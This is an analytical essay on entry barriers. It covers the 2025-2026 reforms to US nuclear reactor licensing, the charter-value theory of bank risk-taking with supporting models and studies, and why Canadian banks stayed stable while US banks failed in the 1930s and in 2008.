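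Congress set up the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, to advise the NRC. The committee was already narrowing its reviews in November 2025. A year later, the NRC issued a rule to limit them largely to "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other important safety issues. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by December 17, according to the investment newsletter *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026).

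The newsletter's figures suggest that this will do little for entry. The committee will no longer have to review 85 expected license renewals, saving an estimated 87.5 hours (about two weeks of one person's work) and $23,000 in travel on each. The beneficiaries are plants that already exist. Congress still requires the committee to review applications for construction permits and operating licenses.

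The broadest proposal came in July 2026 and ran to 553 pages, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). It would let developers begin some site work early, base emergency plans on the risk of their particular reactor, and choose an international quality standard (NRC, 2026). A wider choice of quality standards could lower costs, since nuclear paperwork has made even small parts expensive.

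The NRC did not finish this overhaul on time. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that NRC officials said in March they were on target for November 23. By May the chairman, Ho Nieh, conceded that some rules would be late, partly because of the volume of public comments and partly because the White House now had to review the rules. By September the planned date for the July proposal was February 26, 2027, and Nieh expected the wider effort to continue "well into next year".

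On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026) presents it as a way to speed up building. The act incorporates four nuclear bills, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Summary of the Nuclear Bills*. A Senate version had sections on hearings, deadlines, uranium enrichment and NRC pay.

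### Permits without plants

In September 2026, Greenwald counted more than two dozen developers of advanced reactors working with the NRC toward approvals, far more than the number of vendors in the 1960s. Many firms clearly want to enter, but the count overstates the number of applicants because many of these developers are still in early talks.

In March 2026, the NRC gave TerraPower a permit to build a plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. The review took 18 months instead of the planned 27. By late 2026, the NRC had issued two more construction permits for advanced reactors. According to NRC (2026), the third permit was the agency's first in nearly 60 years for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, the technology that General Atomic had once tried to sell.

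Greenwald expected two other reviews to be similarly fast, taking 18.5 months for Long Mott in Texas and 17 months for Clinch River in Tennessee. X-energy, a newcomer, designed the gas-cooled reactor for Long Mott. GE's joint venture with Hitachi designed the Clinch River reactor, so easier licensing is helping an established vendor as well as new ones.

The new rules cannot explain TerraPower's fast review, which began in 2024, before Trump's order, and ended before Part 53 took effect. Greenwald credits better project management and clearer communication. Pressure from Congress and the White House may also have helped, but the review still used the old technical standards. According to Gayed, nobody had applied under Part 53 by December 2026. The rule had been in effect for only eight months, and a developer with an application already under way would lose time by switching, so the lack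 of applications does not necessarily mean the rule has failed.

The holder of a construction permit still has to raise the money, build the plant and obtain an operating license. TerraPower has a construction permit, the first of the two licenses that utilities needed in the 1970s. Several of those utilities obtained construction permits and later abandoned the plants.

NuScale, which designs small water-cooled reactors, shows that design approval may not quickly lead to sales. The NRC certified an early version of its reactor in 2023 and approved a newer one in May 2025. Gayed still described the company as "pre-revenue" in December 2026. Its shares had fallen 73 percent that year, and shares in Oklo, another reactor startup, had fallen 68 percent. Share prices fall for many reasons, but investors did not seem to think faster licensing had removed the main obstacle.

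### Whether the old rules kept out safe designs

Supporters of reform argue that the old rules made safe reactors too expensive to attempt. Loris (2026) told a Senate committee that outdated regulation raises the price of nuclear power. Nieh has said the July proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism", by which he means safety margins larger than the risk requires.

The exemptions are the strongest evidence for reform. If a rule exists to prevent an accident that can happen only in a water-cooled reactor, making developers of other types seek an exemption costs money and protects nobody. TerraPower's review is weaker evidence. The NRC finished it nine months sooner than planned, but the shorter time alone doesn't show whether the staff cut waste or looked less closely.

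It is also hard to know how many designs the rules kept out. A count of refusals would miss companies that never applied because they expected a long and costly review. But a company that didn't apply may equally have stayed away because gas plants were cheaper, or because no utility would order an untested reactor. The large number of developers in 2026 doesn't settle the question, because subsidies, demand from data centers and political support all arrived at about the same time as easier licensing.

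Some of the proposed changes go beyond fitting rules to new technology. The NRC is reconsidering the assumption that any dose of radiation carries a risk proportional to the dose, and the principle that plants should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Both apply to old and new reactors. If the NRC relaxes them, costs may fall because plants have to provide less protection, though whether that protection was worth its price is a separate dispute.

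### The regulator's independence

The objection to the White House's role is about who decides when a reactor is safe enough. Since 2025, independent agencies such as the NRC have had to submit significant rules to a White House office for review. Trump also fired a Democratic commissioner. In July 2026 Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, threatened to withhold support for nuclear bills over both actions, according to *House Panel Approves Roster Of Nuclear Energy Bills* (Portuondo, 2026).

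The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded in September that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC. Nieh rejected this in an interview for *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026). He said the commission followed general administration policy, as other agencies do, but made its own regulatory decisions. He also said it would miss an 18-month deadline rather than approve an unsafe plant.

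Nieh's distinction between general policy and individual decisions is reasonable. The White House office reviews rules and guidance, and nobody has shown that it changed the outcome of any license application. But commissioners also vote on licenses, and a commissioner who has seen a colleague fired may hesitate to delay a plant that the president wants. The fee caps add a financial reason to finish on time. This doesn't prove that reviews have become worse, but a poor review might not become apparent until years after a plant opens.

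Outside checks matter more if the commission is under pressure, but the reforms also reduce some of those checks. When the NRC extends an existing plant's license, it now sometimes uses a shorter environmental review with no draft for the public to comment on. The advisory committee will also see fewer cases. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance had recommended something similar so that the experts could concentrate on new problems.

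Greenwald favors most of the reforms but wants technical experts alone to write and review the regulations. She argues that a trusted regulator helps American companies sell reactors abroad. New vendors therefore have a commercial interest in the NRC's independence as well as its speed, because foreign buyers would value a license less if they suspected that politicians wanted it granted.

### How long the barrier lasted

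A cost barrier is harder to remove than a numerical limit, which a government can end by changing one rule. The expense comes from hundreds of technical requirements, each with its own justification and its own specialists. This helps explain why the NRC took seven years to issue Part 53 after a law required it, and why it couldn't finish its overhaul in 18 months even under a presidential order.

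Within two years of the ADVANCE Act, the NRC had completed a major review in two-thirds of the planned time, mostly under the old rules. Part of the barrier was the way the agency worked, which managers could change without new regulations. Construction costs will probably take longer to fall than review times, if they fall at all, because much of the cost depends on suppliers, workers and experience gained by building repeatedly.

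Part 52 suggests that reform does little when few customers want the product. For more than thirty years it let companies settle the license before construction, but only two reactors were completed under it. New companies entered in the 2020s, when demand returned, so licensing may have held back fewer companies in earlier decades than its critics believe.

The lower barrier may not last either. Because a later president could revoke the 18-month deadlines, members of Congress introduced a bill to write them into law, according to Nucleation Capital's *Strengthening American Nuclear Energy Act of 2026*. The bill went to committee. An accident could also reverse the trend quickly, as Three Mile Island did. If one happened before TerraPower got its operating license, the company would be in the same position as the owners of plants that were unfinished in 1979.

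## Charter value: whether protected banks take fewer risks

Bank regulators set out to limit the number of banks, whereas reactor vendors became few without any official intending it. For decades after 1935, regulators could refuse a charter to founders with enough money and experience because a town already had enough banks. They defended this as a way to prevent bank failures. Economists later defended the policy more specifically, arguing that a bank with a high charter value lends more carefully because it has more to lose. Researchers have tested this claim with data from the 1860s to the 2000s.

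### The need test after 1935

Before 1935, a bank founder whom federal officials turned down could apply for a state charter instead. The two levels of government competed, because an agency that refused too many applicants would end up with few banks to supervise. Federal deposit insurance, which Congress adopted in 1933, changed this. The Banking Act of 1935 made banks that wanted the insurance pass a federal need test. States could still charter banks, but a state bank had to get approval from the FDIC or join the Federal Reserve before the government would insure its deposits.

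The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Studies in Banking Competition and the Banking Structure* (1966) includes a policy statement on how officials applied such tests. They screened applications for public demand, likely profits and the effect on competitors, because a bank failure can damage confidence in other banks and hits individuals and small firms hard. The statement describes charters as "valuable because they are limited in supply" and says that officials came under intense pressure from applicants and their opponents. It also acknowledges that a few years earlier the controls had caused shortages of banks, after people and industry relocated following the war.

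Peltzman (1965), in *Entry in commercial banking*, compared the years 1936 to 1962 with the period before the 1935 act and concluded that regulation had cut the rate of entry by at least half. The simple average also fell by more than half, from about 17 new banks a year for every 1,000 in existence between 1921 and 1935 (excluding the chaotic years 1933 and 1934) to about 7 between 1936 and 1962.

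Peltzman tried to allow for changes in bank profits, since more people want to open a bank when banking pays well. But restricting entry itself raises profits, so this adjustment probably made the law look more restrictive than it was. Linda and Franklin Edwards reanalyzed his data in 1974. They thought he had overstated the effect but agreed that it was substantial. The simple averages are also flawed, because the earlier one counts suspended banks that reopened and the later one covers years when memories of the Depression may have discouraged founders.

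### Why insured banks gamble

Deposit insurance protects savers, but it also removes their reason to care what the bank does with their money. Suppose a bank's owners put in $6 million and depositors put in $94 million at 3 percent interest, so the bank will owe depositors about $97 million. It can make safe loans that bring in $104 million, which leaves the owners $7 million. Or it can make risky loans that are equally likely to bring in $120 million or $80 million. The risky loans bring in only $100 million on average.

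The owners still prefer the risky loans. If the loans succeed, the owners keep $23 million. If the loans fail, the owners get nothing, and the insurer pays the $17 million that depositors would otherwise lose. On average the owners get $11.5 million, compared with $7 million from safe lending.

Without insurance, depositors who understood the risk would demand $114 million when the risky loans succeed, to make up for getting only $80 million when they fail and still average $97 million. The owners would then keep $6 million half the time and nothing otherwise, so they would choose the safe loans.

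Economists call this temptation moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears the loss. An insurer can reduce it by charging risky banks more, but the FDIC did not adjust its premiums for risk until Congress required it to in a 1991 law.

Deposit insurance had tempted banks to take risks since the 1930s, but serious trouble began only in the early 1980s. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) proposes that protection from competition had made bank charters valuable, and that banks became reckless as competition reduced that value.

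### When a charter is worth protecting

A short model shows how much restraint a valuable charter can provide. A bank earns a profit π each period as long as it lends carefully. Its owners value a profit one period from now at δ times the same profit today, where δ is between 0 and 1. Let V be the value of the bank to owners who always lend carefully. It equals this period's profit plus the discounted value of owning the same bank next period:

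V = π + δV, so V = π / (1 − δ)

The second part, δV, is the charter value, because it is what the owners forfeit if the bank fails.

Now suppose the bank can gamble. With probability p it earns g this period instead of π and keeps its charter. Otherwise it earns nothing and loses the charter. Careful lending is worth π + δV, and the gamble is worth p(g + δV). The bank therefore stays careful if

π + δV ≥ p(g + δV)

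which rearranges to

(1 − p)δV ≥ pg − π

The left side is the charter value the bank can expect to lose by gambling, and the right side is the extra profit it can expect this period. If π is 1, δ is 0.9 and p is 0.8, then V is 10 and the left side is 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8. The bank turns down the gamble if 0.8g − 1 is at most 1.8, which means g is at most 3.5.

Replacing V with π / (1 − δ) gives the largest gamble the bank will resist:

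g = π(1 − pδ) / (p(1 − δ))

This limit is proportional to π, so if new banks enter and halve the profit, they also halve the limit, to 1.75.

| Situation | π | δ | p | Largest g the bank resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected bank | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Entry halves its profit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.75 |
| Owners discount the future more heavily | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.25 |
| The gamble is less likely to fail | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

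The last row suggests that charter value is least effective at deterring gambles that usually pay off. A protected bank would refuse a gamble with a prize of 3 and a 20 percent chance of ruin, but would accept it if the chance of ruin were 10 percent.

Suarez's *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model* (1994) develops a fuller model in which the bank also chooses its deposits, its capital and how much risk to take. In both this model and the simple one, banks switch abruptly from safe to risky lending. In the simple model, a bank facing a gamble with a g of 3 stays careful while its profit falls from 1 to 0.86, then gambles once the profit drops a little further. Profits could therefore decline for years without visible harm until many banks began to gamble at about the same time. Suarez thought this might explain why American bank failures, which were rare in the 1970s,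 averaged roughly 130 a year from 1982 to 1991. Higher interest rates also encourage gambling, because they reduce the present value of future profits.

He also showed that the threat of closure has no effect under perfect competition, because a bank's owners expect only an ordinary return and so lose nothing of value with the charter. The argument therefore applies only to industries in which license holders have rents to protect, which may include AI development.

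### Evidence from large banks and Texas thrifts

Keeley tested his explanation on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks), using data from 1970 to 1986 (the sample is in the working-paper version, Keeley (1988)). He found that companies whose charters had lost value took more risk. A bank can take more risk by making riskier loans or by operating with less of its owners' money.

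Some later studies confirmed the relationship, others found that it depended on the years studied, and one found that well-capitalized banks did not behave as the theory predicts. The results are hard to interpret partly because charter value is hard to measure. A common measure compares the market value of a bank's assets with their book value. But investors will also pay more for a bank that can take risks at the deposit insurer's expense, so a high market value can reflect either a valuable charter or valuable insurance. Bad loans also reduce a bank's market value, so a low value may be the result of risky lending instead of its cause.

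Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, tried to avoid these problems by studying Texas savings and loans, or thrifts, which specialized in home mortgages. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, a new tax law made real estate less attractive, and property prices fell steeply. The collapse wiped out the thrifts' current profits, so only the profits they expected later could discourage them from taking risks.

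Gan first checked whether competition reduced profits. Across 259 thrifts in 1984, those in towns with more thrifts earned less. Gan estimated that thrifts in towns with two earned less per year, by about half a percent of assets, than thrifts that were alone in their town. That is a large difference in a business with thin margins, but the number of thrifts and all the other variables together explained only 5 percent of the variation in earnings.

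To see which thrifts gambled after the crash, Gan then looked at two signs of risk that managers could control. One was direct investment in property development, and the other was brokered deposits, large sums that brokers gathered from savers around the country and placed with thrifts that paid high rates.

| Average share of assets | 1984 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct property investment, urban thrifts | 1.0% | 2.7% |
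| Direct property investment, rural thrifts | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Brokered deposits, urban thrifts | 4.4% | 8.7% |
| Brokered deposits, rural thrifts | 3.1% | 4.9% |

Urban thrifts faced more competitors and increased their risk more, but cities and small towns differ in many other ways, so Gan's main test compared individual thrifts. Those with lower charter values were more likely to take on extra risk, and this relationship became stronger during the crash. A measurement error that stayed the same before and after would cancel out when measuring that change.

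The result may not apply to more tightly regulated banks. Texas law gave thrifts unusually wide freedom over their investments, so little besides the fear of losing future profits discouraged them from gambling. Gan also doesn't attribute all the decade's thrift failures to lost charter value. Most of the failures in the early 1980s happened because interest rates rose sharply while thrifts held old mortgages at low fixed rates.

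### A population threshold in the nineteenth century

Comparing towns with few banks to towns with many is a poor way to measure the effect of competition, because a town's poor prospects may both keep banks away and cause more of them to fail. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, found a case in which a legal rule made entry harder in some towns almost at random.

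After the Civil War, the founders of a national bank had to raise a minimum amount of capital, which doubled if the town had more than 6,000 inhabitants at the latest census. A town that grew from 5,900 people to 6,100 had hardly changed, but opening a bank there now required twice as much capital. The higher minimum applied only to new banks. If existing banks behaved differently on the two sides of the threshold, it was probably because those above it faced less threat of competition.

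Carlson and colleagues digitized more than 110,000 annual balance sheets from over 7,000 national banks, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019). The table gives estimates from a 2019 version of their study, which covers the decades after the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890.

| Outcome over the next ten years | Towns just above the threshold, compared with towns just below | Average |
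|---|---|---|
| National banks entering | 0.25 to 0.3 fewer per town | – |
| Loan growth at existing banks | 13 to 15 percentage points lower | 27% |
| Existing banks that failed | about 5 percentage points lower | 4% |

The estimated reduction in failures is larger than the average failure rate. Since a failure rate cannot be below zero, either banks just below the threshold failed more often than average or the estimate is imprecise. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Existing banks in the protected towns also had more capital relative to their loans and had seized less collateral from borrowers who did not repay, which suggests that they took fewer risks.

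Existing banks slowed their lending soon after the census results came out, before the number of competitors could change, and did so even in towns where that number never changed. The threat of a new rival was apparently enough to make banks lend more, perhaps because they wanted to win customers before anyone else arrived. If so, some of the extra failures came from competition for market share, and charter value explains only part of the result.

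The government did not insure deposits in these years, and there was no central bank to rescue a bank in trouble. Competition therefore seems able to increase risk even when depositors have good reason to watch their bank. But protection also held back local economies. Towns above the threshold had lower farm output per person ten years after the census, and less manufacturing capital per person between 1880 and 1900.

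An earlier episode had similar results. Between 1837 and 1863, several states passed "free banking" laws, which removed barriers to opening a bank. Ager and Spargoli (2013) found that these states had more new banks and more bank failures than states that kept the old system, and that their output per person rose relative to those states.

### Borrowers can gamble too

In the charter model, only the bank chooses the risk. Boyd and De Nicolò (2005) pointed out that borrowers choose risks too, and that expensive loans can push them toward bad risks.

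A shopkeeper who borrows $100,000 for a year might have a choice of two projects. One is certain to return $155,000, and the other returns $200,000 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves the shopkeeper $50,000 after repaying the loan, and the risky one leaves an average of $47,500. At 15 percent, the safe project leaves $40,000 and the risky one $42,500, because the shopkeeper goes bankrupt and does not repay if the risky project fails. A bank without competitors can charge the higher rate and may end up with riskier borrowers as a result, in which case competition would make banks safer.

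Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) combined the two effects. Lower loan rates make each borrower less likely to default, but they also reduce what the bank earns from borrowers who repay, which it needs to cover its losses. In their model, the risk of bank failure can follow a U-shape as competitors enter a market with very few banks, falling at first and eventually rising. If they are right, a regulator cannot assume that fewer banks would be safer without knowing how many the market already has.

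In the nineteenth-century study, easier entry led to more bank failures even though most of the towns had only one or two banks, the range in which an extra competitor might have been expected to help. But each of those banks served a single town, and a modern bank with thousands of borrowers in many places may respond differently.

A second objection is that a valuable charter may itself come from risky business. Saunders and Wilson (2001), in *An Analysis of Bank Charter Value and Its Risk-Constraining Incentives*, found evidence of this. In economic expansions, investors valued banks for their growth prospects, and banks with higher charter values held more capital. In contractions, this relationship could reverse. A regulator who saw valuable charters during a boom might therefore conclude that banks had strong reasons to be careful, even though the charters' value depended on the boom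 continuing.

Economists are still debating the theory. Two recent papers revisit it, according to their titles: Arping (2019), *Competition and risk taking in banking*, and De Nicolò (2025), *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*. De Nicolò helped develop the argument about borrowers twenty years earlier.

### Capital as a substitute for protection

Owners also have more to lose when more of their own money is in the bank. If the owners of the earlier bank with $100 million to lend put in $30 million and depositors only $70 million, the bank owes depositors about $72 million. The safe loans leave the owners $32 million. The risky ones leave them either $48 million or $8 million, an average of $28 million, so the owners prefer the safe loans even if the charter is worth nothing.

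From the late 1980s, regulators raised banks' capital requirements and tied them to risk. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, studied American banks from 1986 to 2003 and found that charter value restrained risk in the earlier years. The effect later weakened, even though the average charter had become more valuable. They connected the weakening with higher capital and closer attention from investors, which reduced the need for charter value to restrain risk.

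Corbae and Levine (2019), in *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry*, reached a similar conclusion from a model and American data. They found that removing barriers to competition made banks more fragile, but that governments could offset this by limiting how much banks borrow and improving how they are run. Management matters because an executive who expects a bonus this year may care less about the bank's future than its shareholders do. In the simple model, such an executive has a lower δ and gambles sooner.

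These studies give fairly good evidence that shielding banks from competition can reduce failures, at least where little else restrains them. The case for deliberately shielding them is weaker, because capital rules give owners a similar reason to be careful without keeping efficient rivals out. The nineteenth-century capital minimum was a barrier to small new banks because it was a fixed dollar amount, but a modern requirement is mostly a ratio, so a bank with fewer loans needs less capital.

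### How the protection wore away

A limit on bank charters protects profits only if customers cannot get the same service elsewhere. In 1933 Congress also limited the interest that banks could pay on deposits. While new banks were scarce, this ceiling let existing banks raise money cheaply. Banks lost some of the gain by competing in other ways, such as convenience. The number of bank and savings and loan offices almost tripled between the early 1950s and the early 1980s. Like the idle plants in the solvent example, some of those offices probably existed only because firms could not compete on price.

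When market interest rates rose in the 1970s, the ceiling kept banks from paying depositors the market rate. Money-market funds, which pool savers' money and invest it in short-term debt, could pay it because they were not banks. The broker Merrill Lynch offered a Cash Management Account that worked much like a checking account. These competitors did not need a bank charter, so the need test could not stop them. According to Kroszner and Strahan (2014), in *Regulation and Deregulation of the US Banking Industry*, banks stopped supporting the ceiling once such rivals appeared, and in 1980 Congress passed a law to phase it out.

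Banks also lost protection from each other. States had long restricted branches, and some had banned them. Many of these restrictions date from the early nineteenth century, when states earned fees from the banks they chartered and so had a financial interest in keeping other banks out. In 1970 only 12 states let banks open branches anywhere within their borders. Between 1970 and 1994, 38 states loosened their rules, and a 1994 federal law then opened the way to branches across state lines. Kroszner and Strahan attribute part of this change to the automated teller machine. Once customers could get cash without visiting their own bank, small banks gained less from a local monopoly and had less reason to lobby for one.

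Looser branching rules increased competition, yet banks seem to have become safer, which does not fit the charter value theory well. Furlong and Kwan cite research showing that operating costs and loan losses fell after states allowed branching. One explanation is that a bank with branches in many places is less exposed to trouble in any one of them. Better-run banks also took business from badly run ones. Because branching changed several things at once, it is a poor test of the effect of competition alone.

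Meanwhile, the need test became easier to pass, though the law still required officials to consider need. James Saxon, who became Comptroller of the Currency in November 1961, approved new banks much more freely than his predecessors. Entry jumped, fell back by 1966, and began to climb again in 1968. From 1962 to 1983, banks opened at about the same average rate as from 1921 to 1935. In Colorado around 1980, founders were applying mainly for state charters, but the *Business Law Newsletter* expected that to change, partly because of a "pronounced liberalization" at the Comptroller's office. Founders could again choose between regulators, which made it harder for any one regulator to be strict.

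Entry had recovered long before the bank failures of the 1980s, which complicates Keeley's explanation. The timing would fit a slow loss of charter value followed by a sudden switch to gambling, but it would also fit the interest-rate and property shocks of that decade, which would have ruined some careful banks too.

Business continued to move outside the licensed banks. Between 2004 and 2007, banks shifted more than $500 billion in loans off their balance sheets into separate entities that borrowed short-term from investors. Kroszner and Strahan think they did so at least partly to escape capital rules. Investors could refuse to renew their lending if they lost confidence in the loans, and this vulnerability contributed to the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Both high capital requirements and restricted entry can push risky activity toward firms the regulator does not license.

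### Few new banks after 2008

After the financial crisis, federal regulators issued very few new bank charters, although the formal need test had fallen out of use long before. Cato Institute (2019) describes a dispute over the cause. Some scholars think that founders lost interest because the gap between what banks charge borrowers and what they pay depositors had narrowed. Others blame regulation. By one count, about 40,000 federal rules applied to lending and related businesses just before the crisis, up from about 10,000 in 1970, and the Dodd-Frank Act, the main reform after the crisis, added more than 27,000 to the federal code. New banks are nearly always small, and surveys of banks suggest that compliance costs rose most for small banks.

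As with reactors, it is hard to tell whether the cost of regulation kept firms out or few wanted to enter. The number of rules does not show which, since a thousand minor rules may cost less to follow than one major one.

The reason founders stayed away also affects how safe existing banks are likely to be. If compliance costs kept out founders who could have made money, existing banks kept some extra profit and had a reason to protect it. If founders stayed away because banking no longer paid well, existing charters were worth less too, so banks had not much to lose even with few new competitors.

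## Concentration and stability: Canadian and US banks in the 1930s and 2008

Canada came through both the Depression and the financial crisis of 2008 without a bank failure, and both times it had far fewer banks than the United States. Calomiris and Haber, in *Fragile by Design*, count twelve systemic banking crises in the United States since 1840 and none in Canada. But American law restricted entry into banking more than Canadian law did, and those restrictions were a large part of why the United States had so many banks. Even if Canada's record favors having few banks, it therefore doesn't support restricting entry.

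### How the two structures arose

American states first restricted bank branches partly to protect the revenue they earned from the banks they chartered. Kroszner and Strahan report that in the early nineteenth century banks supplied more than a tenth of state revenue in a dozen states, and most of the state revenue in Massachusetts and Delaware. States often confined a bank to one town or county and protected it there from other banks' branches. The strictest states had unit banking, which limited each bank to one office. Until the early 1990s, Illinois could forbid a bank to open a branch within a set distance of another bank's main office.

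These rules limited who could serve each town, not how many banks the country could have, and a country with thousands of towns ended up with thousands of banks. In 1927 Congress gave the states authority over the branches of national banks too. Some banks got around the limits by forming holding companies that owned banks in several states. In 1956 Congress stopped these companies from buying banks in a new state without that state's permission, which no state offered until Maine did in 1978.

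Canada chartered its banks nationally and let them open branches across the country. In *Stability in the Absence of Deposit Insurance*, Carr, Mathewson and Quigley (1995) count 39 chartered banks in 1890 and 8 in 1966. Most of the banks that disappeared had merged with others, and Carr and colleagues find no binding legal barrier to entry. Between 1900 and 1929 the government issued 25 new charters but only 11 of the certificates a bank needed to start business. From 1930 to 1966, three independent Canadian groups obtained charters, but none raised enough capital to open. Carr and colleagues suspect that the market had room for only a few banks of efficient size, in which case licensing had little to do with the small number.

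The number of banks in a country is a poor measure of how much choice customers have. A common measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in percent, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 towns of equal size. One has unit banking, with a single bank in each town. The other has ten national banks, each with branches in 400 towns.

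| | Banks in the country | Banks in each town | National HHI | Local HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit banking | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Nationwide branches | 10 | 4 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The country with a hundred times as many banks has a monopoly in every town.

Something similar happened when American states lifted their limits. From the early 1980s the number of banks fell by more than 40 percent, mainly through mergers, while the number of bank offices rose by more than a third. Concentration within metropolitan areas stayed flat or fell. Removing a restriction on entry therefore left the country with fewer banks but at least as much local competition.

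### Branches and bad harvests

About 9,000 American banks suspended payments between 1930 and 1933. Some later reopened, but more than a fifth of the country's banks failed. Canada had about ten banks, and none failed, although its economy shrank roughly as much as the US economy.

The usual explanation is that Canadian banks spread their loans over many regions. Suppose each of 100 farm towns has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its crop in any year, and that borrowers in a town that loses its crop default on a fifth of their debt. Every bank has capital equal to 9 percent of its loans. If each bank lends in only one town, about ten of the 100 banks fail in an average year. A bank that lends equally in ten towns fails only if five or more lose their crops in the same year, which has about a 1 in 600 chance of happening.

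This protection comes from having branches and does not require a small number of banks. A hundred banks could each lend in ten towns, with ten banks competing in every town, and each would be as safe as if the country had only ten banks. Branches also don't protect banks from a shock that hits every town. If borrowers everywhere default on a tenth of their loans, all the banks fail, with or without branches.

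The Weyburn Security Bank was the one Canadian bank that resembled an American one. Its thirty branches were all in southern Saskatchewan, where crops were poor in 1929 and 1930. Its depositors began moving their money to larger banks. The government's inspector thought the bank was solvent but urged its manager to sell, and the Imperial Bank bought it in 1931.

American evidence supports the same conclusion. In Arizona, Mississippi and South Carolina, banks with branches failed much less often than banks without them during the farm slump of the 1920s, according to research that Kroszner and Strahan cite. Their own figures show that before states admitted banks from elsewhere, when the capital of a state's banks grew one percentage point more slowly, its lending grew about 0.8 points more slowly. Afterwards the link was about 40 percent weaker, because banks with money from other states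 could keep lending.

Diversification does not guarantee safety, however, because a bank can respond to it by taking other risks. A study found that large American bank holding companies were better diversified than small ones but no less risky, because they made riskier loans and held less capital.

Safe banks do not guarantee a steady economy, as the Depression in Canada showed. *Bank Failures, Financial Restrictions, and Aggregate Fluctuations* models the Canadian and US banking systems from 1870 to 1913 and contradicts the conventional view of how banking panics affect the business cycle.

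### Whether the Canadian banks were solvent

The comparison also assumes that Canada's banks were sound in the 1930s, which some economists dispute. Kryzanowski and Roberts (1993), in *Canadian Banking Solvency, 1922-1940*, restated the banks' accounts at market values and concluded that only one surviving bank was solvent. They argue that the others stayed open because the government implicitly guaranteed all deposits, stood ready to lend, and encouraged troubled banks to merge early with healthier ones. In their view, nationwide branches mattered mainly by making this policy easier to carry out.

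A bank can be insolvent at market values without missing a payment. Suppose it owes depositors $95 million and holds bonds that cost $100 million but would now sell for $90 million. The bank survives if depositors wait until the bonds pay out in full, but it cannot repay them if they all withdraw their money now. A regulator who lets such a bank stay open is practicing forbearance.

Most of the banks' loans had no market price, so Kryzanowski and Roberts estimated their value. According to Carr and colleagues, they marked down ordinary loans in line with an index of economic activity and loans backed by securities in line with an index of securities prices. Carr and colleagues object that banks usually held collateral worth considerably more than the loan and could ask for more collateral as prices fell. A borrower could then go bankrupt without costing the bank anything.

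They also found working papers from a 1944 audit of the Bank of Nova Scotia, the fourth-largest bank in 1930. The bank lost $15.95 million from 1931 to 1935, equal to 46.7 percent of its published equity and reserves. In 1931, the worst year, its profits covered none of the losses, and it charged them to an unpublished reserve, which fell from $8.9 million to $2.4 million. The published reserve stayed at $24 million. From 1932 on, the bank's earnings covered its losses.

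The audit is good evidence that the Bank of Nova Scotia was solvent, but it does not refute Kryzanowski and Roberts's broader claim, because they had also found one solvent bank. The audit also weakens another argument in Carr and colleagues' paper, that Canadian banks were stable partly because depositors watched them closely when nobody insured their deposits. Depositors could not have seen from the bank's published accounts how much of its reserves it had used up.

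Kryzanowski and Roberts (1999) replied that none of the new evidence was inconsistent with forbearance, and that their critics had trusted accounting figures too much. Wagster takes a middle position in *Bank Capital and Implicit Government Support*. He finds that the banks increased their capital by 30.5 percent from 1927 through 1930, which helped them withstand the stock-market crash. After the gold standard was abandoned in late 1931, they became insolvent at market values, and implicit government support carried them through 1932 and 1933.

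Wagster's account seems the most plausible because it explains why the banks did well at first without assuming that their assets held their value while prices collapsed. If it is right, both the state and the structure of the banks contributed to Canada's record in the 1930s.

### Who stood behind the banks

Before the Depression, Canadian depositors could not count on a rescue. The table shows six of the twelve bank failures between 1890 and 1966, using figures from Carr and colleagues.

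| Bank | Year | Share of Canadian deposits | Loss to depositors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banque du Peuple | 1895 | 3.80% | 24.8% |
| Ontario Bank | 1906 | 2.28% | none |
| Sovereign Bank | 1908 | 2.00% | none |
| Farmers' Bank | 1910 | 0.16% | 100% |
| Bank of Vancouver | 1914 | 0.05% | 88.0% |
| Home Bank | 1923 | 0.90% | 52.7% |

People who held a failed bank's notes, which circulated as money, fared better. They had lost nothing since 1881, according to Statistics Canada's *Bank Insolvencies*, and from 1890 a redemption fund protected them. Shareholders fared worse because, under a rule called double liability, they could lose their investment and then have to pay in as much again.

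Another explanation for Canada's stability is that its large banks supported one another, which depends on there being few of them. A passage from Calomiris and Haber's book, which Econlib reproduces, describes how the Bank of Montreal let small banks fail but organized the other banks when a larger failure threatened the whole system, as in 1906 and 1908. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Let it Fail?* traces this cooperation to changes in banking law in 1890 and 1900. It argues that social ties among bankers and officials, more than market discipline, kept banks from abusing the help.

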